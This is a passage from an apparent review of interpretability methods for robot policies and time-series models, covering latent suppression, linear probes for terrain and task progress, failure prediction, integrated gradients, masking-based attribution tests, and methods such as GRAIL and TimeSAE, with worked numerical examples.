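| An earlier 30 steps | 58.3% |
| Whole episode | 16.7% |
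| Last 30 steps, random latent | 91.7% |

Suppressing a latent for a whole episode therefore overstates its role at any one event. A few disturbed steps put the robot in a position it rarely encounters, which may cause later failures. Suppression did more harm in the earlier period than in the last 30 steps, but the researchers had chosen the earlier period to cover the steps where the latent was most active, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Grant and colleagues found stronger evidence that the beginning matters. On GR00T, removing features only early in the episode reduced success from 100% to 70.3%, almost as much as removing them throughout (69.5%). Removing them only in the middle or at the end reduced it to about 86%.

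### Events that leave the hand's path unchanged

If the cup slips out of the gripper while the arm is carrying it in a straight line, the hand continues along the same path, so there is no waypoint and therefore no event. A tighter waypoint tolerance wouldn't help, because the path doesn't bend. A latent that responded perfectly to slipping would not score any higher for doing so. Jin and colleagues say their method misses slips and switches to a different object, and they leave events based on contact, force and object motion to future work.

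Events can instead be changes in an object. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) studies a video model, V-JEPA, on first-person recordings and compares its latents with the moment an object changes state. The reviewed latents were more active around that moment. Their peak time was only weakly related to when the change occurred in the clip, so a preference for a fixed part of the clip doesn't explain them well. They seem to respond to how hands and objects look around a change, which may be different from detecting the change itself. A camera may not capture a slip inside a closed gripper, so the record of that event would probably have to come from a force or touch sensor.

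### Gait phase

Walking is repetitive, so researchers can divide it into phases. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) uses "phase structure" to mean that similar postures and motions recur in a fixed order, and reports one for a policy that controls HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. According to a follow-up, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026), the method groups similar states and picks the number of groups that makes the next phase most predictable from the current one.

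The follow-up points out that long phases look predictable under this criterion even if their order is random, because when a phase lasts 20 steps, the next step belongs to the same phase 19 times out of 20. The method also failed to find suitable phases for two other simulated walkers, Ant and Walker2D. Because it groups states of the body, it would find phases in any regular gait, even if the network has no internal variable for them.

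Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Phase*, instead sort states by phase first and then measure the network. They trained walking policies for Spot, a four-legged robot, using either plain networks or SimBa, a design with normalisation and residual connections. For each state they computed the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how much each of the 12 joint commands changes when each input changes slightly. They averaged this matrix over many states and calculated its effective rank from the singular values σ:

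effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ

This is roughly the number of independent ways the inputs affect the commands. Two equal singular values give 2, while two with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

Averaged over all states, the two designs had nearly the same effective rank, 9.77 for SimBa and 9.85 for plain networks. But the designs differed when the researchers separated swing-dominant states, with at most one foot on the ground, from stance-dominant states, with three or four. The effective rank of SimBa policies was 1.36 higher in swing than in stance, while for plain networks the difference was 0.11. Each of the 15 SimBa policies had a larger difference than any of the 15 plain ones.

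The result depends on the scale of the inputs. The researchers divided each input by its typical spread. When they used raw units instead, the differences shrank to 0.30 and −0.08, which is not statistically significant. Plain networks also developed a difference between swing and stance when trained with twice as many passes over each batch, so the network's design is not the only cause.

These groups are also much coarser than the phases of a stride. They are based on how many feet support the body, so a robot that is standing still counts as stance-dominant. States with two feet down belong to neither group. Training rewarded Spot for trotting, a gait in which diagonal pairs of legs alternate, so the comparison probably leaves out much of its normal walking. A latent for "left foreleg in the air" would be hard to find this way, because the same group can also include states in which that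 leg is the only one on the ground. Finding it would require a separate contact record for each leg.

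## What a probe shows about stored and used information

A contact record for each leg would give researchers the labels needed to train a probe. Probes are easier to apply to sensor data than the other tools from language-model research, because physical quantities can serve as labels. For text, someone has to decide what to label and then annotate it. A simulator already records the slope of the ground at every step, and whoever generates an artificial time series knows its frequency because they chose it.

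### Fitting and scoring a probe

A common probe for continuous quantities is ridge regression. From activations hᵢ and known values yᵢ, it finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ(yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term keeps the weights small, which helps when many entries of the activation are nearly copies of each other. The network itself stays frozen. Researchers then apply the probe to held-out data and compute

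R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of the held-out values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

R² can be negative on held-out data, but not on the data used for fitting, where the probe could always set w to zero and predict the average. Suppose three held-out stairs are 10, 12 and 14 centimetres high and the probe predicts 14, 12 and 10. The squared errors add up to 32 and the squared deviations from the average add up to 8, so R² is −3. A negative score means that the relation the probe found in its training data does not hold in the held-out data. The layer may still contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

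The held-out data should come from separate episodes. Neighbouring time steps are almost identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training data into the test set. R² depends on how much the quantity varies. A typical error of one centimetre gives an R² of 0.96 if the standard deviation of the heights is five centimetres, and 0 if it is one centimetre.

### Readable without being used or learned

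The usual objection to probes is that later layers may never use what a probe can read. With sensor data there is a second problem, which is that the quantity may already be a linear function of the input. Suppose the input x contains an elbow angle and the first layer computes h = Wx. If W loses no information, some matrix W⁺ satisfies W⁺W = I. Any quantity y = c·x then equals

c·(W⁺h)

so a linear probe on h can read it exactly. This works even if W consists of random numbers and nobody has trained the network.

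Four controls address these objections:

- Probe the raw input. If that works as well as probing the layer, the network has not made the quantity easier to read.
- Probe an untrained copy of the network. Random nonlinear layers also compute new functions of the input, so this is often harder to beat than the raw input.
- Shuffle the labels. A flexible probe can memorise arbitrary labels, so its score on the real ones should be much higher.
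- Project the direction out of the activation and let the network continue.

Only the last control tests use. It replaces h with

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

after which the probe gives the same reading for every input. That is true by construction, so the evidence has to come from the network's behaviour. If the behaviour stays the same, the network may ignore the quantity, or it may have a second copy in other directions. If the behaviour changes, the edit may have removed something else along with the quantity, and a comparison with random directions helps to rule this out.

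Grant and colleagues applied this test to π0.5. Their ridge probes predicted each dimension of the robot's action with an R² of 97% to 98%, and the robot failed its tasks when they projected the probe directions out of the activations. The policy evidently depends on something in those directions. But actions are the easiest case, because they are the output the network computes from these activations, so the directions that best predict them are likely to be the ones the network uses.

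### Terrain in walking robots

In *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues (2024) gave an early hint that a network controlling a walking robot might represent the ground under the robot. Their transformer controls a humanoid from its history of joint readings and actions, without a camera. They recorded the last hidden layer's activations on six terrains and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that places similar activations close together. The points formed six clusters, one per terrain, although training had used no terrain labels.

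However, the robot's hip and knee angles changed with the slope, and it applied more torque on sand than on a hard trail. The network's inputs therefore differed by terrain, so a plot of the raw inputs might have shown the same clusters.

In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used ridge probes to measure terrain information in blind controllers they had trained for a humanoid and for the Go1, a four-legged robot. Each controller has a recurrent memory and a shared layer, followed by two more hidden layers that lead to the joint commands. During training, a separate decoder had to reconstruct the robot's velocity, its noise-free sensor readings and a map of the ground's height from the shared layer, so these quantities are readable there by design. It was unclear whether they would still be readable at the last hidden layer, which the reconstruction loss does not train directly.

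The researchers probed for each quantity twice, once for its true value in the simulator and once for the decoder's estimate of it. These are the R² values at the humanoid's last hidden layer:

| Quantity | True value | Decoder's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity of the body | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Angular velocity of the body | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Joint velocities | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Forward slope of the ground | 0.66 | 0.93 |
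| Height map of the ground | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The layer matches the network's estimate of the ground more closely than the actual ground, as expected for a robot that can't detect a stair before touching it. When the humanoid's foot first hit a stair, the decoded slope rose to 0.175 radians, while the true slope was about 0.3. The decoded slope overshot to more than 0.5 within half a second and moved towards the true value once the foot stood on the first step, a second after the impact. This delay suggests that the network builds up its estimate over several contacts rather than passing on only its current readings.

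Other scores are less informative. The direction of gravity relative to the body, which indicates how far the robot is tilting, is one of the controller's inputs. A probe on the raw input would recover it almost perfectly, so the R² of 0.69 on the humanoid and 0.85 on the Go1 shows how much of that input the layer retains, not what the network has computed. The combined score for all 50 of the humanoid's sensor readings was 0.97, although two groups of readings scored only about 0.5. It weights each reading by its variance, so well-decoded readings such as the previous action, which also scored 0.97, must dominate it. The previous action's high score is unsurprising because the network computes its next action directly from this layer and successive actions tend to be similar.

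The decoder's height map was less readable on the Go1 (0.72) than on the humanoid (0.92), while gravity was more readable. Pan and colleagues suggest that the Go1 represents terrain more through the tilt of its body and the humanoid more through the shape of the ground. But a four-legged body probably tilts more on stairs than an upright one, and a larger spread in tilt would raise the R² for gravity even if the probe's errors stayed the same size.

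On the Go1, the probe for the true position of step edges had a negative R². The decoder also had trouble with edges and tended to reconstruct stairs as a smooth ramp. Training by squared error favours this because it rewards predicting the average of the possible stair shapes, which is a slope when the robot can't tell where the edges are.

None of these probes tests whether the legs respond to the stored terrain. Policies retrained without reconstruction targets earned less reward and reached lower terrain levels, so the extra objective helps training. But retraining changes the whole network, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the stored terrain on the legs. A direct test would project the height directions out of the last hidden layer while the robot climbs.

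### Known parameters of artificial series

Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, avoided the problem of finding labels by generating their own data. They used seven concepts:

- trends
- level shifts, where the series jumps to a new level
- variance shifts, where its spread changes
- random walks
- AR(1) series, where each value is a fixed fraction φ of the previous one plus noise
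- sums of sine waves
- time-warped sine waves, which speed up and slow down

They fed the series into Chronos and MOMENT, another pretrained time-series model, and averaged each layer's activations over time. They then trained linear probes on these averages to recover the series' parameters, such as a trend's slope or a wave's frequency.

Trends, level shifts and φ were easy to read, but frequency and time-warping were hard. Most concepts were readable by the second layer and got only a little easier to read after that, while variance shifts kept getting easier to read in deeper layers. Every concept was easier to read in Chronos than in MOMENT.

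The success with trends is weak evidence that the models learned anything, since the best-fitting slope of a series x is

Σ(t − t̄)xₜ / Σ(t − t̄)²

which is a linear function of the series. A probe on the raw numbers could recover it without a network. The result for φ is more interesting because estimating φ requires products of neighbouring values, which no linear probe can compute from the raw series. Frequency isn't a linear function of the series either, and there the models' layers helped much less.

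The ranking of concepts is also less certain than it looks, because Pandey and colleagues scored the probes by mean squared error instead of R², and mean squared error depends on each parameter's scale. Suppose slopes range evenly from −0.1 to 0.1 and frequencies from 1 to 10. Always guessing the average slope gives an error of only 0.003 but an R² of 0, while an error of 0.5 on frequency corresponds to an R² of 0.93. Their plots of the activations do support the ranking, since series with similar frequencies or warps did not form orderly groups.

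Probes trained on single concepts had higher errors on series that combined two concepts. Yet the activation for a mixture was almost exactly the sum of the activations for its parts, with a cosine similarity close to 1 in most layers. The clearest exception was a sum of sine waves combined with a level shift.

These two results are compatible. If e₁ and e₂ are the activations for the two concepts, a probe for the first one returns

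w·(e₁ + e₂) + b = (w·e₁ + b) + w·e₂

The last term is an error unless e₂ is perpendicular to w. If the probe's slope estimate is 0.5 from the trend alone and the level shift adds 0.3 along the same direction, the estimate will be 0.8. Interference can therefore affect a probe even when the features add perfectly. Some of this interference comes from the data rather than the network, because an upward jump halfway through a series makes its best-fitting line steeper.

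The cosine similarities may also overstate how well the activations add. A large average shared by all activations would raise the similarities, as it did for the cluster centres in DINOv2.

### Task progress and coming failure

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, trained linear probes to read task progress, which no sensor measures, from a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on simulated tabletop tasks. They defined task progress as the share of an episode's time that remains, 1 − t/T. Probes at the first layer of the policy's language model reached an R² of 0.95.

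Flexible probes did much better on the real labels than on shuffled ones, so memorisation doesn't explain the score. But this is a weak test, because a probe could predict the remaining time from anything visible that changes steadily during an episode, such as the arm's distance from its starting point. A weaker form of the signal was already present in PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which π0.5 was built, before any training on robot data.

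A more demanding test changes the input and checks whether the probe's reading changes correctly. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a quantity weakly decodable if a probe works on ordinary data, and strongly decodable if it also passes this test. They changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, and left the images unchanged. A robot that is about to put down a pear has made no progress with the apple, so the probe's progress reading should have fallen, but it hardly changed. The probe had apparently learned to estimate from the images how much time had passed.

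The researchers then trained a probe at a later layer on examples with swapped instructions, all labelled as no progress. This probe did respond to swaps, but its R² on ordinary episodes was only 0.33. Since every swapped example had the same label, the probe may just have learned to detect when the instruction and the scene don't match.

They also tried to steer the policy by moving the activation along the probe's direction, by an amount corresponding to a fifth of the episode's progress. The readings of probes at later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the episode. This was a narrow test with one direction, one layer and one strength. It also illustrates that the best direction for reading a quantity may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose an activation is h = (p + n, n), where p is progress and n is something unrelated. The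 direction (1, −1) reads p exactly because it cancels n. But progress moves the activation along (1, 0), so an edit along (1, −1) also changes n.

A probe can still be useful for monitoring without any causal role. If the robot gets stuck, the decoded progress stalls, and the gap between progress and elapsed time can trigger an alarm. The researchers scored this alarm by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad episode scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing gives 0.5. On unfamiliar tasks, the alarm reached 0.85, compared with 0.92 for the best detector trained on disturbed episodes. On unfamiliar kinds of image disturbance, it reached 0.96, compared with 0.89.

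Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, predicted failure directly. They recorded 500 episodes of OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, 51.6% of which succeeded. They then trained logistic probes, which output a probability, on activations averaged over the last 40 steps. On held-out episodes, the AUROC was 0.80 with raw activations and 0.81 with SAE latents.

This includes the late steps of failed episodes, when a warning may no longer help. Successful episodes end early, so almost every episode still running near the time limit is a failure, and a predictor that always predicts failure would be accurate there. Rogers and colleagues therefore estimated a point of no return for each failure, after which the policy almost never succeeded. To find it, they restored saved simulator states and ran the policy four times from each. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.65 with raw activations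 and 0.71 with SAE latents, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

Even these lower figures may not show that the activations contain information about how an episode is going. OpenVLA's success rate varied from 12% to 80% between the ten tasks, and ranking the 500 episodes by their task's success rate, without using any activations, would give an AUROC of about 0.70. The probes could have relied on the same differences between tasks, because they used activations at image positions, which reveal the scene and thus often the task. Training a separate probe for each task would remove this shortcut.

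Raising the predictor's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced false alarms from 64% to 14% of successful episodes, but it also reduced the share of failures caught before the point of no return from 88% to 33%. The researchers describe the SAE latents linked to failure as markers of failure, not causes. One of them was strongly active when the robot stood almost still next to a coffee pot it had failed to lift.

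### Instructions that a policy stores but often ignores

The contrast between stored and used information is starkest for language. Grant and colleagues gave five VLAs correct, empty, negated and otherwise altered prompts. In each policy, a linear probe on the late layers identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy, but the type of prompt often had little effect on the policy's behaviour. Given a prompt not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 episodes. Changing the object named in the prompt also had no statistically significant effect on where the robot's hand ended up.

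How far a policy ignores its prompt depends on the scene. In LIBERO-Object the scene usually gives the task away, while in LIBERO-Goal the same scene allows several tasks:

| Policy | Suite | Success, correct prompt | Success, empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 100% | 96% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Object | 93% | 70% |
| π0.5 | Object | 91% | 31.6% |
| SmolVLA | Object | 89.2% | 0% |
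| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Goal | 97% | 0% |
| π0.5 | Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% |

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies encode the prompt but use it only when they can't determine the goal from the scene. This fits OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T well but fits SmolVLA poorly, since SmolVLA failed completely without a prompt even when the scene made the goal clear.

An empty prompt removes information without requesting a different action. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead told four policies to pick up a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, the policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in at most 13%. Two of the policies behaved similarly on real robots. Yet linear probes accurately identified the requested object from the policies' activations.

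The high probe scores show only that information about the prompt's words survives to the late layers, not that the policy has connected "apple" with the apple on the table. The prompt is part of the input, so a probe on an untrained copy of the network might also distinguish an empty prompt from a negated one, or identify the object a prompt names.

Language does influence these policies. Jiang and colleagues found that replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced π0.5's success on LIBERO-Goal from 98.0% to 11.7%. Changing the instruction also altered the actions they decoded from intermediate layers, even though the robot usually ended up at the old object.

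Grant and colleagues showed that the stored goal can control behaviour under some conditions. In the same test as on X-VLA, π0.5 succeeded in 12 of 150 episodes when filler replaced the instruction. Adding the difference between the instruction and the filler as a single direction at an early layer raised this to 113, while a random direction of the same size gave 6. The true instruction gave 139. However, no other instruction competed with the added goal, and the policy already pursued that goal in that scene.

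## Attributing an output to a continuous signal

Replacing an instruction with filler shows how much a policy depends on the whole instruction. Researchers use attribution to estimate how the output would change without a smaller part of the input, such as a word, a pixel or a sensor reading. In a text, they can delete the word or replace it with a mask token. But a sensor always reads something, so there is no obvious way to leave a reading out. Setting it to zero just replaces it with another reading, which may mean a straight arm for an elbow sensor and means the average price for a standardised price series.

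### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, makes this choice explicit. The researcher picks a baseline x̂, an input that stands for "no information", and moves in a straight line from there to the actual input x. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, write the score of input i as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dt

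where f is the network's output and the integral averages its gradient over the points x̂ + t(x − x̂). The score is therefore the distance the input moved, multiplied by the average sensitivity along the way. All the scores add up to f(x) − f(x̂), a property known as completeness.

Take f = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁. From the baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points (2t, 3t), so

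IG₁ = 2 ∫₀¹ 3t dt = 3

IG₂ = 3 ∫₀¹ 2t dt = 3

From the baseline (1, 1), it runs through (1 + t, 1 + 2t), and

IG₁ = 1 ∫₀¹ (1 + 2t) dt = 2

IG₂ = 2 ∫₀¹ (1 + t) dt = 3

The scores add up to 6 in one case and 5 in the other, because f(1, 1) is already 1. Both sets of scores are correct, but the first explains the output's difference from 0 and the second its difference from 1.

Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. If the path first raises x₁ from 0 to 2 and then x₂ from 0 to 3, x₁ gets no attribution and x₂ gets all 6, because the output stays at zero until x₂ changes.

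Because of the factor (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ), a sensor reading equal to its baseline always scores zero. If the baseline is zero for every joint, a straight elbow gets no credit, even if the robot acts as it does because its arm is straight. Using the average posture as the baseline has the same problem, since any joint at its average angle then scores zero.

### Masks and inputs the network never saw

Perturbation methods replace part of the input with filler, such as zeros, an average or noise, and measure how much the output changes, so they don't need gradients. But the masked input may be unlike anything in the training data. Flattening the spike of a heartbeat, for example, creates a trace that no heart would produce, and the network's response to it may reveal little about real heartbeats. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*,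 point out that accuracy may then fall because the masked data differ from the training data, rather than because the mask removed anything important.

The choice of filler for masked readings can greatly affect the measured performance. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) masked the 10% of readings in brain recordings that their method, TimeX++, rated most important. The classifier's performance fell to 0.845 with averages as filler and to 0.355 with zeros. When a random 10% was masked instead, performance was about 0.94 with either filler, so a random control would not have revealed the filler's effect.

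Neighbouring readings in a slowly changing signal also share information, so a network can often infer a missing reading from the ones beside it. If f = max(x₁, x₂) and both readings are 1, setting either to zero changes nothing, but setting both to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0. A method that masks one reading at a time would therefore give both a score of zero. Masking longer stretches helps, but requires choosing their length. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) reports a related weakness: the same readings can get inconsistent scores in overlapping sliding windows.

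### When importance has no location

Kechris and colleagues built a small classifier by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. Its inputs are cosine waves of about 1 Hz in one class and about 4 Hz in the other. One channel passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and the other passes those above. A ReLU and an average over time then measure how strong the remaining signal is.

If the waves start at a random phase, the class can't be identified from a single reading, because the value at any given moment has the same distribution in both classes. The classes differ only in how fast the values change. Integrated gradients (IG) still divides its score among time points, and it produced a map with regular peaks that explains very little.

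Their solution is to change coordinates before attributing. Let T be an invertible, differentiable transform, such as the Fourier transform, which describes a signal by its frequencies, and let z = T(x). The score for component i is then

IGᵢ = (zᵢ − ẑᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(T⁻¹(z))/∂zᵢ dt

For complex numbers, such as Fourier coefficients, the formula uses twice the real part. The network stays the same, and the scores still add up to f(x) − f(x̂). In the hand-built classifier, the 1 Hz component now received the whole score for a 1 Hz wave, and the 4 Hz component received it for a 4 Hz wave. For a single channel, the score has an exact formula, ab/π, where a is the wave's amplitude and b is the filter's gain at that frequency.

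A change of coordinates can alter the scores considerably, even when the function, baseline and path stay the same. In the product example, IG gave each input a score of 3. The same point, (2, 3), can also be described by the mean of its two values, m = 2.5, and half their difference, h = (x₁ − x₂)/2 = −0.5. Since x₁x₂ = m² − h², IG from a baseline of zero then gives 6.25 to m and −0.25 to h.

The researchers also examined a network that estimates heart rate from real data recorded by an optical wrist sensor. In one recording, the estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, and the map highlighted the heart's frequency and twice that frequency. In another, the estimate was off by 26.78 beats per minute, and the map highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart. Deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, while deleting the top 3% of time points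 changed it by 10.

That comparison is somewhat biased toward the frequency map. A heartbeat is nearly periodic, so a few frequencies contain most of the signal, whereas 3% of the time points contain about 3% of it. Random frequencies are also a weak control, because most of them contain very little of the signal. Deleting random frequencies changed the estimate by 8.5. It is fairer to conclude that frequencies describe what this network uses more compactly than time points do.

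Other signals need a different transform. For a seizure detector, Kechris and colleagues separated brain recordings into statistically independent sources. Deleting the highest-scoring source changed the predicted probability of a seizure by 0.178 on average, compared with 0.008 for a random source. For the forecasting model TimesFM, they separated an artificial series into a trend and a seasonal pattern. In a long-range forecast, the trend's contribution was off by 21% and the seasonal pattern's by 5.1%, so most of the error came from underestimating the trend.

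The researchers warn that a badly chosen transform still gives clean-looking maps, which may mislead. They used only a zero signal as the baseline. No single transform did best on every dataset. On one benchmark score, the cepstrum, which is based on the logarithm of the spectrum, reached 0.795 on a dataset of brain recordings, while the Fourier transform reached 0.141. On a dataset from semiconductor manufacturing, the cepstrum reached 0.244 and the Fourier transform 0.772.

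### Testing the maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes a basic check, which is to randomise a network's weights, or the labels it learns from, and see whether the attributions change. If a map hardly changes when random weights replace the trained ones, it can't explain what the network learned. The paper also analyses a very simple convolutional network and shows that IG can act as an edge detector, highlighting outlines in the picture whatever the network does with them.

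A linear network shows how this can happen. If f = Σwᵢxᵢ and the baseline is zero, IG gives input i the score wᵢxᵢ. Randomising the network changes wᵢ but not xᵢ, so a spike ten times as high as the other readings will probably still stand out. Kechris and colleagues respond to the edge-detector result with their ab/π formula, in which the frequency map does depend on the network's filter. But their proof covers only one filter and pure waves, so it doesn't rule out the problem for IG in general. Passing the randomisation test is also weak evidence that a map is correct, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

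Ismail and colleagues therefore tested maps on data where they knew which values mattered. They generated series with 50 variables and 50 time steps and shifted the values in one region up for one class and down for the other. The networks classified these series with over 95% accuracy, yet most combinations of network and attribution method failed to identify the region. The methods often found the right time steps but marked nearly every variable at those steps as important. The researchers improved the maps by scoring time steps first, then scoring variables only within the important steps.

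For real data, nobody has a known answer, so researchers usually mask the readings with the highest scores and see whether the prediction suffers. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, examined this practice with five attribution methods, two types of network and four public datasets. They replaced up to half of each series in two orders and computed the degradation score:

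DS = average of (p_least − p_most)

Here p_least is the probability of the predicted class after replacing the least important readings, and p_most is the probability after replacing equally many of the most important ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the ranking made no difference.

On FordA, a dataset of engine recordings, the best method scored 0.205 on one of the networks, with zeros as filler. Baer and colleagues then subtracted half the difference between the two classes' scores, which gave −0.001. If the classes have equally many examples, this is the score of the worse class, because (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2 is the smaller of a and b. The other class must then have scored about 0.41, so the method appeared to work for one class and not at all for the other, a difference hidden by the average. On a similar dataset, FordB, the best score fell from 0.182 to 0.026. The drop was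 smaller on a dataset with seven classes (0.290 to 0.229), though averaging over many pairs of classes may hide some of the effect there.

Baer and colleagues suspect that the classifiers associate the filler with a class. If the network classifies a flat line as class 0, filling a class 0 series with zeros won't lower the probability of class 0, however good the attribution is.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, generated series of 150 steps, each with one pattern hidden in noise. The pattern was a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend, and it was either stronger or longer in class 1, which gave eight datasets. The maps overlapped better with the pattern's true location for class 1 in seven datasets, but the degradation score was better for class 0 in six. Within each class, the correlation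 between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

This counts against masking tests, but the known location of the pattern is also an imperfect standard. A network may recognise a level shift by its edges, and a correct map would then leave most of the shift unmarked. When the classes differ in pattern length, a 30-step pattern can be told from a 60-step one because it ends sooner, so the quiet stretch after it is part of the evidence, even though the ground truth counts that stretch as irrelevant.

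Such benchmarks are now easier to build with *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), a software package that generates series with known patterns and measures, for example, how much of a map's total score falls inside the right window. Baer warns that networks may learn shortcuts, such as an accidental difference in signal statistics between the classes. Standardising each series can create such a difference. Suppose 40% of each series is shifted, by 1 in one class and by 2 in the other, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. After standardisation, the noise outside the shift has a standard deviation of 0.90 in the first class and 0.71 in the second, so a network could tell the classes apart without using the shift. The eight-dataset study also standardised its series, so this shortcut may have been available to its networks.

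Recent scores depend heavily on the dataset. Zheng and colleagues compared maps with known locations by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. IG scored 0.869 on one synthetic dataset and 0.330 on another. TimeX++, which trains one network to select readings and another to turn the selection into a realistic series, scored 0.947 and 0.759 on the same two datasets. A method designed for time series isn't necessarily better than IG. Dynamask, a masking method of this kind, did worse than IG on all five datasets in the comparison.

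### From where to what

Even a correct map of time points leaves the reader to work out what is important about them. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the output to parts that specialists already name, such as a heartbeat's P wave, QRS complex (the main spike) and T wave. It describes each region by a few numbers, such as its level, slope and peak. To remove a region, it generates a plausible replacement that fits the signal on either side. It can also attribute the output to the patient's age and sex.

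The scores are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values from game theory. A Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding a part, taken over all orders of adding the parts. For x₁x₂ with the baseline (1, 1), adding x₁ first raises the output from 1 to 2, and adding it after x₂ raises the output from 3 to 6. The average increase is 2, the same as with IG. Owen values use only the orders that keep each region's features together.

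For one abnormal beat, GRAIL found that the level of the QRS complex was 4.9 standard deviations above normal and added 4.16 to the log-odds of the diagnosis. This is much more informative to a cardiologist than "sample 110 was important". In a network that detects a thickened heart muscle, age had the highest score in 62.5% of cases, ahead of every part of the signal, which a map of time points could not have shown.

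Menadjiev and colleagues evaluated GRAIL by correlating each part's score with the network's response when that part was removed. They replaced removed parts with generated content in some tests and a fixed filler in others. They compared GRAIL with twelve versions of other methods.

| Dataset | GRAIL, generated | Best other, generated | GRAIL, fixed | Best other, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.872 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.568 |
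| Single heartbeats | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 |
| Thickened heart muscle | 0.657 | 0.463 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
| Engine recordings (FordA) | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 |

GRAIL wins clearly when the test uses generated replacements, which GRAIL also uses to compute its scores. With a fixed filler, it loses on all four datasets, though on heartbeats it remains competitive with several other methods. The paper reports both results to expose this kind of circularity, but its claim that GRAIL also wins on real data under the other methods' own test doesn't fit these numbers.

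Generated replacements can also be unrealistic. The GRAIL paper reports that the generator's uncertainty was badly calibrated, including on datasets where GRAIL scored best. The paper does not test whether the explanations help specialists. GRAIL's fast version is a network trained to imitate the full calculation for one model, so the randomisation test would require retraining it for every randomised copy of that model.

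Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, learn the parts from data instead. They train an SAE on the series themselves, not on the network's activations, and they only need the network's predictions. Besides reconstructing the series x, the encoder E and decoder g have to preserve the prediction, so the loss includes

‖f(x) − f(g(E(x)))‖²

To remove a concept, TimeSAE switches it off in the code and decodes the rest, which should give a more realistic series than masking would. The faithfulness score is the squared change in the prediction. On ETTh1, a dataset on energy demand, TimeSAE scored 2.12 and the best of ten other methods scored 1.90. On heartbeats, another method scored slightly higher, at 1.86 against TimeSAE's 1.78.

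A larger change counts as better here, so concepts may score well by covering a lot of the series as well as by being correct. The paper's test of which loss terms matter can't show whether this happens. The test also lists scores for a synthetic dataset that match those given for ETTh1 elsewhere in the paper, so one set may be mislabelled.

TimeSAE's concepts are patterns in the data to which the predictions respond, and the network may have no internal variables that correspond to them.

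### The same map from different features

Researchers can apply attribution to an internal feature by letting f be the strength of a latent instead of the final output. The map then shows which readings activate the latent on a given input, relative to a baseline. This could be useful for joint angles, which are hard to interpret from their values alone.

One map doesn't determine what the latent computes. At (2, 3) with a baseline of zero, each reading gets a score of 3 whether the latent computes x₁x₂, which needs both readings, or the weighted sum 1.5x₁ + x₂. A second example can distinguish the two. At (4, 3), the product gives scores of 6 and 6, and the sum gives 6 and 3.

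The hand-built classifier has the same ambiguity. One of its channels passes everything below 2.5 Hz, but the classifier's map for a 1 Hz wave shows only 1 Hz because the input contained no other frequency. The map alone could therefore be mistaken for evidence of a 1 Hz detector. Kechris and colleagues recovered the shape of both filters by repeating the attribution with waves of many frequencies. The same approach could reveal what a latent in a trained network responds to, but not whether later layers use it.

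## Do forecasting networks hold more features than dimensions?

Attribution to a latent is useful only if the latent is a sensible unit. The usual argument for treating SAE latents as units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. It is still unclear whether forecasting networks use superposition, and two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions.

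### What superposition predicts

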